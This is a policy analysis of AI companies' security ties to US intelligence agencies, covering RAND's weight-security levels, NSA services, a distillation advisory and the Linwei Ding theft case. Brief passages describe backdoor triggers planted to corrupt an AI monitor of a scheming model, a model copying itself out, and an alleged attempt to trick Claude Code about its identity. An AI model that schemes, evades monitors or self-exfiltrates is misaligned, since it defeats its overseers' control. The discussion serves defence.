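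In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI lists contractual bans on government customers using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. It also says that companies should not settle such questions alone. The critics worry about what happens when a company insists on limits that its customer rejects. After Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits on military use, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

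Within AI safety, the main objection is to a race. Gideon Futerman wrote *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) in response to *Situational Awareness*, where Aschenbrenner writes in the introduction that an "all-out race with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, is what happens "if we're lucky". Futerman is concerned about securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to a nation's survival so that extreme measures seem justified. He finds Aschenbrenner's account very similar to the most dangerous narratives that the scholar Sears had studied, because it puts national security so far above everything else. He also thinks Aschenbrenner hardly considers a pause, is too pessimistic about international cooperation, and is too optimistic that a race to AGI would not lead to nuclear war.

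Officials do talk this way. In October 2026 prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices. According to Frudd, Clayton said the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race" mattered to national security. The case is at least as good a reason to search the offices as it is to try to win that race.

The other four premises matter to an AI company only if the fifth is true. Nearly everyone accepts that the NSA spies, keeps secrets and buys AI, but those facts would be tolerable if a company could take the agency's threat reports and still turn down its other requests. The best evidence against the critics would be a company that accepted security help, refused an important request, and kept receiving the help. New rules would answer part of EPIC's complaint but probably wouldn't remove all of the distrust. Horowitz, a former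 Pentagon official, argues in his piece with Nguyen that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, so the critics would want to see officials obey the rules for some time. Futerman would presumably want to see security officials support a pause or an agreement with China when one was on offer.

Keeping the agencies at a distance does not solve the problem of theft. Ladish shares most of the critics' fears. He worries about a government monopoly on one of the most powerful technologies ever, mentions documented government abuses, and wants systems to hold officials accountable. He still supports a public-private partnership because he knows of no other way to keep foreign states out. Opponents of a partnership need another way to address theft, such as pausing frontier development so that there is less worth stealing, or getting help from a civilian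 agency such as CISA.

### The case for splitting the work

The third position follows from the difference between security and alignment. Its supporters can reason as follows:

1. Theft and foreign spying are problems that the agencies understand well.
2. Whether a model does what people intend is a different problem, and it calls for different experts.
3. A safety test is worth more if someone independent can check the method and the result.
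4. A company can get help with spies without giving the agencies authority over those tests.

The agencies should therefore help with theft and foreign spying, and other bodies should test how models behave.

Anthropic's 2025 submission comes close to this. The company wanted the intelligence community to share threat information, but wanted the government's testing to stay with the Commerce Department. It asked the White House to keep Commerce's AI Safety Institute and to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body in the same department, develop the tests in consultation with the intelligence community. The fit is imperfect because the tests were meant for national security risks, such as help with biological weapons, and not for misalignment. Anthropic also wanted the Department of Energy and the DNI to study what it would take to keep "highly agentic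 models" secure and under control, which would give the head of the intelligence community a say in a problem that a strict division would leave to others.

The argument for independent checking appears in criticism of the June 2026 order. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, "with no outside validation". Ropes & Gray calls it a significant choice to give that decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST. The order covers only hacking ability, where the NSA's expertise is hard to replace, so the argument for moving the tests elsewhere is weakest here. The objection would be stronger if the NSA began to judge whether models deceive their users.

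Former officials may seem to support this position more clearly than they do. Nguyen notes that Biden's framework sent the testing of frontier models through NIST, while Trump's brings it in-house. He wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and to set the limits on domestic surveillance, because he doesn't think the executive branch should set them alone. But he describes evaluation and a test range as parts of the national security agencies' own machinery, and he does not ask the agencies to give up testing. He supports the third premise but does not accept the conclusion. The Hoover Institution's (2024) design for a public-private AI partnership treats the choice between civilian and military control as one of the basic choices.

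The position depends most on premise 4, because a division of labour is useful only if the work divides cleanly. There are two reasons to doubt that it does. One is that security can hinder research. The agencies would want few people to have access to the most capable models, while the testers would want many, so someone has to settle the disagreement.

The other is sabotage, a security failure that can cause misalignment. The Apollo paper describes a company that uses a trusted AI to watch a more powerful one for signs of scheming. An attacker could corrupt the watcher by planting hidden triggers in its training data, without stealing anything. A well-behaved model might be an easier target, because its developers would put fewer controls around it. The NSA might recognise the intrusion without understanding its effect on the model, while alignment researchers might notice odd behaviour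 without suspecting an attack.

Repeated cases of this kind, in which two separate teams each missed half of the problem, would be good evidence against splitting the work. Signs that civilian testers couldn't do their job without classified knowledge would be good evidence too. If the NSA published its general criteria and let outsiders check its judgements, the case for moving its tests elsewhere would be much weaker.

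### Where the positions part

The disagreements that remain are mostly about facts, and some of the facts are secret:

- Supporters of a partnership think companies can't reach state-level security alone. Their opponents need companies, perhaps with civilian help, to do well enough.
- On spies and insiders, a warning from an agency could save a company's weights. It could also cost an employee a job on the strength of evidence that nobody is allowed to see.
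- Ladish wants the government involved largely because it has the best attackers. To a critic, an agency that breaks into systems for a living may prefer to keep quiet about a flaw in a company's software.
- American law limits what the NSA and the CIA can do at home. Critics doubt that the limits are strong enough, while Aschenbrenner wants the government to use more of its power over AI employees, through vetting and the threat of prison.
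- An agency that buys a model may be a demanding customer who makes it safer, or one that punishes a company for setting limits.
- The argument from time depends on how far behind China is. The agencies make some of the most important estimates, and they have reasons to take the threat seriously.
- Supporters of a split think that secrecy and a focus on foreign rivals make the agencies poor judges of a model's own conduct. If they are wrong, there is less reason to keep the tests away from the NSA.
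- Even a partnership that stopped every thief could make researchers, foreign customers and the public less willing to believe what an AI company says about safety.

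## What agencies can add to the protection of model weights

Supporters of a close partnership claim that no company can keep a determined state away from its weights without the government's help. Whether they are right depends on what a state can do that a criminal gang can't, and on what a company would have to build to stop it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 study, is the usual starting point for both questions. Sella Nevo and his co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They built a scale from the answers, which security engineers at the companies now use.

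### RAND's attackers and security levels

The team sorted attackers into five classes by money, skill and access, from amateurs up to the best-resourced states. It then set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, a second login factor, access logs |
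| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, a program against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect weights while in use, four independent layers |
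| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

From SL4 up, the team wants the most critical protections in hardware because it no longer trusts software with them. For example, if a device on the only line out of a server room limits outgoing data to one megabit a second, a thief who controls every computer inside would still need about 93 days to get a terabyte out. Text takes up little space, so the same line could carry roughly two million 750-word answers a day to customers. A service a hundred times busier would need a line a hundred times faster, which would let a thief take the terabyte in under a day. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some found them incredibly useful and others found them ineffective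 and harmful to legitimate use, possibly because they had different services in mind.

The team also listed 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine groups. They include stolen passwords, bribed staff, tampered equipment, leaked radio signals and armed break-ins. For each one, experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defenses. They judged that eight of the 38 were probably feasible only for attackers at the level of a state service. A company that has only dealt with criminals may have no defense against those eight.

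RAND's team wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving all of it would "likely require assistance from the national security community". It did not work out what that assistance should be, because it had limited the study to what companies can do for themselves. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 defenses would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The agencies' help would make a difference only if the truth lies between these views, since companies wouldn't need it in the first case and it wouldn't be enough in the second. RAND's examples of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several US intelligence agencies, which lends some support to the second view.

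### Where the companies stand

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo reviewed the companies' public security commitments as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned to move to Security Level 2 (SL2) for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had promised no specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

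Those were promises about future models, and a company's actual defenses may be better than its promises. In RAND's 2026 study of protecting AI methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most frontier developers might already follow the measures at the lower levels. But developers do not appear to be close to SL5, the top level. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, brings together about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators. It wants a frontier company to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic both contributed to its first draft standard, so the companies presumably accept that they are years away.

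Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for an attacker with about 1,000 people, knowledge years ahead of anything public, and up to $1 billion to spend over several years. They are mainly concerned with protecting a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. They note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, the first year of the task force's target, so such a model may well exist before the security is in place.

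Their design keeps the model on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, where only tested and signed code may run. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing data should stop a thief from taking the weights even if every other defense fails. Staff would have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Researchers who study a model's inner workings, as much alignment research requires, would have to work inside the enclaves.

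A company that accepted help with this design to guard against spies would also be better able to contain a model that tried to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as an insider threat and say that defenses against foreign states would largely cover it, though they have not yet written measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI.

Civilian organizations do much of this work, so a company that mainly wants written standards can get them without the NSA. The program of a July workshop published by NIST (2026) includes talks on the SL5 draft, on a RAND standard for SL3, and on a framework from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST has also drafted its own guide to threats against AI data centers and possible solutions. These efforts respond to the criticism in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts,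 that no security standard existed specifically for such sites.

### What a company could buy elsewhere

Warnings of specific foreign operations are the hardest kind of help to buy. Commercial security firms learn mostly from the networks they protect, so they tend to see an attack only after it has begun. The NSA can sometimes learn about the plan from the attacker's side. But Bailey Bickley, who runs the NSA's work with defense suppliers, said in an interview published by ClearanceJobs that while the agency has unique insight into foreign states' plans, it "rightly" can't see how they are targeting American companies' networks.

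The best warnings therefore come when companies and agencies share what they know. In its review of fiscal year 2024, the NSA (2024) describes how tips from several companies led it to hackers who were probing defense suppliers for a known flaw. It alerted the suppliers before anyone had detected a break-in, and further work with them revealed more of the methods of hackers backed by China. But companies cannot get warnings on demand, because an agency can give one only if it was listening in the right place and can pass on what it heard without exposing the source.

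Former officials can share some of what they know about how states attack. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, contributed to the SL5 draft. But former officials can't share classified details, and their knowledge becomes outdated. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. This secrecy is a particular problem for detecting whether equipment was tampered with before delivery. RAND wants even a data center's air conditioners checked, but inspectors who don't know how states tamper with hardware may not know what to look for. Nevo wants the NSA and CISA to teach AI companies the government's techniques for auditing software.

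A company can easily hire people to test its defenses by attacking it. The NSA uses a commercial product from the firm Horizon3.ai for the free test attacks it offers defense suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*. State-level attacks are much harder to buy because they often depend on zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a powerful zero-day in the Chrome browser. A commercial tester would have to pay that for one client's exercise, whereas a state service already has a stock of zero-days and can reuse them cheaply. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises led by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA, using zero-days, physical break-ins, deception of staff and the login details of a supposed rogue employee. The agencies would have a reason to hold back their best tools, because using a secret flaw risks exposing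 it.

Companies need the agencies less for securing buildings. The ODNI publishes construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and Thiergart and colleagues adapt those rules so that the company's own security chief, instead of a government official, approves the finished site. A company could therefore hire builders and follow the rules now. Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals from which an eavesdropper can sometimes recover data. The government calls this problem and its remedies TEMPEST. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing standards rarely require enough protection against leaked signals outside classified sites.

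Cost is the larger obstacle. Nevo thinks a full-scale SL5 data center would cost tens of billions of dollars and probably won't happen without government support. He would have the Defense or Energy Department lead construction and the intelligence agencies contribute counterintelligence.

Secure chips have to come from the chipmakers. An AI chip at SL5 would keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside its protected core, so a thief who controlled the rest of the server would get nothing useful. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and that makers of commercial chips do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. New chip features take years to develop, so AI companies need to press the chipmakers while designs can still change.

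The NSA could speed this up a little. It already oversees security evaluations of commercial products for the government's classified and military networks, and certified 72 components in fiscal year 2024. Nevo also wants the government to release anti-tamper technology that it has sometimes considered too sensitive to share. But he would have CISA or CAISI test AI hardware.

### The NSA's free services for defense suppliers

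The June 2026 memorandum promises AI companies technical support similar to what defense suppliers receive, so the suppliers' experience is the best available guide. According to AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center began in December 2020. In its first year the center disclosed several software flaws so that vendors could fix them, including five critical ones in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. By 2024 it had grown from one partner company to more than 1,300, and 1,000 companies had enrolled in its free services.

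NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* describes four of them:

- a filter that blocks connections to malicious internet addresses, partly using leads from signals intelligence;
- a search of the company's internet-facing systems for weak points, with a ranked list of repairs;
- a private channel through which NSA analysts share unpublished information about threats and answer questions;
- automated test attacks on the company's internal network.

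Any company with a Pentagon contract, or access to the Pentagon's non-public information, can join, and commercial providers run some of the services. Members have no duty to report break-ins to the center, though their contracts may require them to report elsewhere. That should reassure an AI company that wants help without disclosing its internal affairs.

The program's 1,000 companies make up about half of one percent of defense suppliers, which GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) puts at about 200,000. The results among those who joined look good. In August 2025 Bickley said that automated tests at some 200 suppliers had found more than 50,000 vulnerabilities, and that companies soon dealt with over 70% of them. According to Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers* (2025), one test took five minutes to find more than 3 million sensitive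 documents on nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. The NSA counted 3.4 million blocked threats among just over 20 suppliers to US forces in Europe, and credited its own intelligence for 3.2 million of them.

All of these numbers come from the NSA. They cover flaws found and connections blocked, which are easier to count than thefts prevented. A good commercial filter might have blocked many of the same connections, and the agency doesn't compare its results with those of one.

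Bickley says that about 80% of suppliers are small businesses, and a free scan can do a lot for companies like that. A frontier AI company has a professional security team that should already be running scans and filters, so it would benefit most from the private channel to the NSA's analysts. The program was designed to reach many small firms cheaply, so it doesn't show whether the agency could give a handful of AI companies the close, continuous attention that SL5 implies.

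### The distillation advisory of September 2026

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) is the main public test so far of what the agencies can offer AI companies. It addresses distillation rather than the theft of weight files, but RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes because its study also covers the mimicry of models. One of RAND's SL3 measures limits how many questions a single account may ask, but distillers can get around that limit by opening more accounts.

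The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say that DeepSeek used the material to train its R1 and V3 models, which would make its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading. They allege that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi-K3 model, and that Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer service. They accuse MiniMax of trying to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing that it was a MiniMax product. StepFun allegedly sought to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model. Z.AI allegedly drew on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as recently as mid-2026.

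They also describe how the companies buy access through gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. The companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their software switches to another pathway when a provider blocks one.

The agencies give little evidence for their detailed claims. They list models and dates for each company but don't show account records or explain how they traced the traffic, and some of the details are questionable. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it for a later update, though the agencies don't say so. Their list of 18 models distilled by Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, and counts one Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and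 as Nano Banana. None of this clears the accused companies, but it suggests that nobody checked the lists very carefully.

Much of the accusation was already public. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had complained of Chinese distillation earlier in 2026, according to Axios. The April White House memo described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The agencies were vaguer than Anthropic about volume. They wrote of "millions of exchanges" for all six companies together, while Anthropic had already alleged more than 16 million by three of them with its models alone.

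The advisory brings together allegations involving several American developers, and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account of the practice. Spies would be most useful for investigating the claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. The agencies repeat this claim in their case against the companies but give no basis for it. It is also a much weaker charge than saying that the government directed the distillation.

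China's foreign ministry called the April memo "slander", according to an Ars Technica report summarized in 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*. The ministry said this more than four months before the advisory, so it doesn't answer the advisory's specific claims about each company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* and MeriTalk both reported the accusations without a reply from any of the six companies.

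The practical advice doesn't depend on whether every accusation is right. Help Net Security lists the signs that the agencies tell providers to watch for:

- use around the clock, without the pauses of a human customer;
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once;
- an unusual balance between use through subscriptions and use through the developer interface;
- groups of accounts that behave in a coordinated way;
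- sudden changes in identifying data.

Experienced fraud teams would probably think of most of these themselves. A single company would find it harder to get providers to share the addresses, volumes and timing of suspicious requests. According to 4o4-ai, the April memo promised American companies access to government intelligence on distillation. The agencies cleared the September advisory for unrestricted release, so it may leave out the most useful things they know. Any company that received a private briefing can judge the agencies' help better than the public can.

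Some of the countermeasures could interfere with safety research. The agencies suggest limiting the reasoning that suspected distillers see, varying the answers they get, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. A researcher who runs thousands of automated tests overnight can look like a distiller, and if the company swaps the model without telling her, her results will be for the wrong model. The agencies advise companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a company can tell only the ones it knows about.

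## Spies, insiders and warnings: counterintelligence at AI companies

Encrypted chips and limits on outgoing bandwidth do little to stop an engineer from stealing documents he needs to read for his job. Catching him, and whoever may have recruited him, is the work of counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies should have an advantage over companies in this work, because no company may lawfully intercept a foreign recruiter's messages. Yet the agencies played almost no visible part in the best-documented case of theft from an American AI developer, by the Google engineer Linwei Ding, until two days before he planned to fly to Beijing.

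### From a recruiter's message to an FBI search

In the textbook insider case, a foreign intelligence officer poses as a recruiter or consultant, pays an employee for something harmless, and gradually asks for more until the employee is handing over secrets. Ding's case also began with a recruiter, but that recruiter was apparently genuine.

Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019, where he worked on the software that lets thousands of AI chips work together as one computer. According to The Wire China, which covered his trial, he began exchanging messages with a headhunter in China, Julian Li, in August 2020. Li introduced him to six Chinese companies, with little success. In April 2022 Li passed on a call invitation from the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. Ding took the call in May, and on May 21 he uploaded his first batch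 of Google files to a personal account. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800 at the time.

He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal site into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them. He eventually moved more than 14,000 pages this way. Among them, prosecutors identified secrets about Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other makers' chips, the software that coordinates both, and a custom network card, but no model weights.

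Ding left Rongshu in spring 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. To get into MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that funds and trains start-ups, he listed a Google vice president he had never met as a reference. Prosecutors said he created an email account in the man's name and installed a voice changer the day before MiraclePlus was due to call. On November 24, 2023, he pitched Zhisuan at the program's investor conference in Beijing and promised in a slide to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

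### What Google could see

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google limited sensitive documents to staff who needed them, logged file transfers, and restricted network access for employees travelling in China. Its system was supposed to raise an alert when an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. These defenses look strong as described, but prosecutors had a reason to present them well, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it.

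Ding gave his badge to his intern and asked her to scan it from time to time while he was in China. Google didn't flag the mismatch between the scans and his location. The intern testified that he hadn't told her the purpose of his trip, and that colleagues often scanned each other's badges after Google ordered staff back to the office.

Google's investigators also had far more data than they could read. At the trial, Google security staff said one monitoring system logs about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, while another tool records six million uploads and downloads. Matt Linton, who worked on the investigation, said Ding's copying and pasting had removed the authors' names and folder labels that the upload tool used to recognise sensitive files.

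Google noticed a smaller upload in early December 2023. An investigator called Ding on December 8, when it was one in the morning in China. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any company information. The investigator closed the case without finding the far larger uploads of 2022 and 2023.

Three weeks later someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing presentation. Google's security staff suspended Ding's access within an hour, reviewed his records and found the old uploads. They referred him to the FBI on January 5, 2024. FBI agents learned he had a one-way ticket for January 7, got a warrant and searched his house on the morning of January 6.

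Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That seems fair for the badge and for the investigation that ended with a signed promise, but less fair for the monitoring, since any company that logs millions of transfers a day will miss some that look ordinary.

### What the FBI and the spy agencies could add

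The FBI had powers that Google lacked. Its agents could search a house and seize devices. Google ran Ding's personal accounts, but the FBI obtained a warrant for their contents and found the files there. In their haste, the agents took Ding away for an interview without reading him his rights, and the judge kept the interview out of the trial.

Foreign-intelligence collection might have helped catch Ding earlier, because much of the evidence was in China. In late 2023 he met a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials of a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing, and applied to a Shanghai talent program that recruits specialists from abroad. An agency that could read those organizations' files might have found his name and warned Google. But Ding had finished the main copying by the spring of that year. Only his messages with a headhunter and a private start-up could have led to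 a warning in time to prevent it, and foreign intelligence services have little reason to read such messages.

Nobody has publicly identified who tipped off Google. Ding gave his talk in front of an audience, and MiraclePlus published a summary of it the next day, so the tip could have come from a competitor or former colleague as easily as from an intelligence agency.

The court's findings also make it harder to treat the case as spying. In January 2026 a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew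 that his conduct would benefit a foreign government, as the charge requires.

The jury heard evidence that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies, but the main problem was that it dated from late 2023, months after the copying. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties. He thought the later evidence suggested only that Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

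The theft convictions stood. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defense asked for three months of home confinement. On September 1, Chhabria, who called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", sentenced Ding to a year less a day. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

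Ding has appealed his conviction, and the Justice Department has appealed the acquittal. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked companies under a 2023 law on trade-secret theft. MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but prosecutors say Ding gave one of its affiliates a seven percent stake in return for capital. China's commerce ministry told reporters that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

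How much damage Ding did is uncertain. The defense's expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents in dispute, and prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anyone. They did show that he downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

One case can't show what most thieves are like, and this one reached court partly because Ding advertised himself. He put his employer's name on a slide, which a trained agent wouldn't do. The agencies' advantage over companies should be greatest against such agents, who are also the least likely to appear in public records. Still, Ding's case shows that an ambitious employee can steal secrets as a spy would, without an intelligence service behind him. Against such an employee, a company's own controls matter more than anything the CIA or the NSA could collect.

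### The OpenAI breach that stayed in-house

Google called the FBI within about a week of the tip. OpenAI did not call the FBI in 2023 after a hacker got into an online forum where its employees discussed their latest technology. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024).

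OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They didn't tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, or the FBI, because they didn't believe the hacker had ties to a foreign government. Fortune (2024) linked the episode to Aschenbrenner, who wrote a memo to the board warning that the company was doing too little to stop foreign theft. His case for close government involvement in AI security therefore draws partly on his experience at a company that had decided to handle a breach on its own.

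The executives may have been right about the hacker, but a company is poorly placed to judge whether an intruder works for a foreign state. Its logs can show which pages the intruder opened and which internet address he came from, though a state service can easily rent an address or hire a criminal. The FBI can compare the intrusion with others it has investigated, and the NSA may recognize the intruder's tools from its own intelligence collection abroad. A company that calls the FBI only after concluding that a foreign state is involved makes that judgment without the agencies' most useful help.

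OpenAI also had less to lose by keeping quiet than by reporting, at least in the short run. A report might have led to interviews with staff, demands for documents and a leak to the press. If officials want companies to report doubtful cases, they will have to make reporting less burdensome.

### Vetting and clearances

The June 2026 presidential memorandum offers AI companies help with vetting their people. American employers can already buy a background report on an applicant's criminal record, past jobs and similar matters, with the applicant's written permission. But most private employers can't routinely give lie-detector tests. They also can't reject people because of their national origin, and they generally can't reject a permanent resident for not being a citizen unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

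Only the government can grant a security clearance. Applicants need an agency or contractor to sponsor them and a job that involves classified information. They list their foreign contacts, travel, debts and past addresses on a long form, and investigators check the answers and interview people who know them. Automated checks continue after the clearance is granted. With narrow exceptions, applicants must be American citizens.

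Security clearances are useful for a few people at an AI company, such as the security chief and the analysts who need to read classified warnings, but they suit the research staff poorly. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so a company that required clearances for anyone with access to its model weights would shut out much of its workforce. It would also have trouble getting clearances for citizens, because a company's own secrets aren't classified.

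Vetting at the time of hiring would probably not have stopped Ding. He joined Google in May 2019, and his first known message to the headhunter came more than a year later. That is the argument for an insider-threat program, which monitors employees for changes after they are hired: large downloads, access to files unrelated to their jobs, undisclosed second jobs, odd travel. RAND's scale requires such a program from SL3 up. A good one also gives colleagues an easy way to raise concerns. Ding's intern might have asked someone about the badge if Google had treated badge lending as a serious matter.

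Insider-threat programs mostly flag innocent people. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing, and its software catches four of them but wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. Investigators would get about 54 names, 50 of them belonging to innocent people. If they quietly asked everyone on the list about the files, the harm would be limited to some awkward conversations. Suspending everyone would punish mostly innocent people, and starting with those who had relatives in China would single people out for their family ties.

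Help from intelligence agencies could shorten a company's list of suspected employees, but it could also make the list more dangerous to the people on it. If an official had warned Google that a particular Beijing start-up was courting chip engineers, its investigators would have known what to look for in every employee's records. If an official passed on an employee's name without the evidence, the company would have to either ignore the warning or dismiss someone who had no way to answer the accusation. Warnings about recruiters and front companies carry much less of that risk, and officials can often give them without revealing how they know.

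### What the China Initiative cost

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022 to pursue Chinese economic espionage and trade-secret theft, is a warning to anyone designing a similar program for AI companies. The department never published a full list of cases, but in 2021 reporters at *MIT Technology Review* compiled their own, counting 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the cases involved economic espionage or trade-secret theft, and nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though many of the others were in China and beyond the reach of American courts, or still awaiting trial.

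Many of the academic cases instead concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor at the University of Tennessee, went on trial for allegedly hiding such ties while doing research for NASA. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him of every charge (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021). The Biden administration ended the initiative the following February and said it would pursue Chinese espionage by other means. Ding's prosecution was part of that effort, and prosecutors told his jury that wanting to help China succeed isn't a crime.

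The damage spread beyond the defendants. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and thinking about leaving doesn't mean someone will leave. The same researchers found that departures sped up after 2018. The pandemic and better-paid posts in China probably account for some of that, but the data don't show how much.

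Departures matter for security because people take what they know with them. Yuan Ye, Rongshu's chairman, asked Ding whether confidentiality rules covered Google's internal library. Ding answered that they covered the documents but not the knowledge of someone who had left the job. That answer suited Ding, but an engineer who resigns and moves to Shanghai can legally use most of what he has learned. One of Ding's employees compared Ding to Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who left the United States during the anti-communist scare of the 1950s and went on to help build China's first satellite and its missiles. Investigators who frighten similar scientists into leaving the United States could give China more than it would gain from theft.

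### Warnings from the Five Eyes

General warnings carry less risk of wronging anyone, and the agencies have issued many. In October 2023 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' security services appeared together in public for the first time, meeting technology leaders at Stanford University to talk about theft by China. Christopher Wray attended for the FBI and Ken McCallum for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, along with their counterparts from Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

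McCallum said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10,000 MI5 gave in 2021, which covered approaches through fake profiles by hostile states in general over five years. Both figures count only approaches, not the people who replied or gave anything away, and MI5 hasn't published the data behind them.

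The five services also released guidance called "Secure Innovation", aimed mainly at young technology companies. It advises them to learn who might target them, then to build security into their workplace, products, partnerships and growth. A year later the five governments published more detailed advice for start-ups, on subjects such as checking investors and travelling abroad. The advice is sensible for a small company that has never employed a security officer, but it has little to offer Google, whose rules already covered every mistake that Ding exploited.

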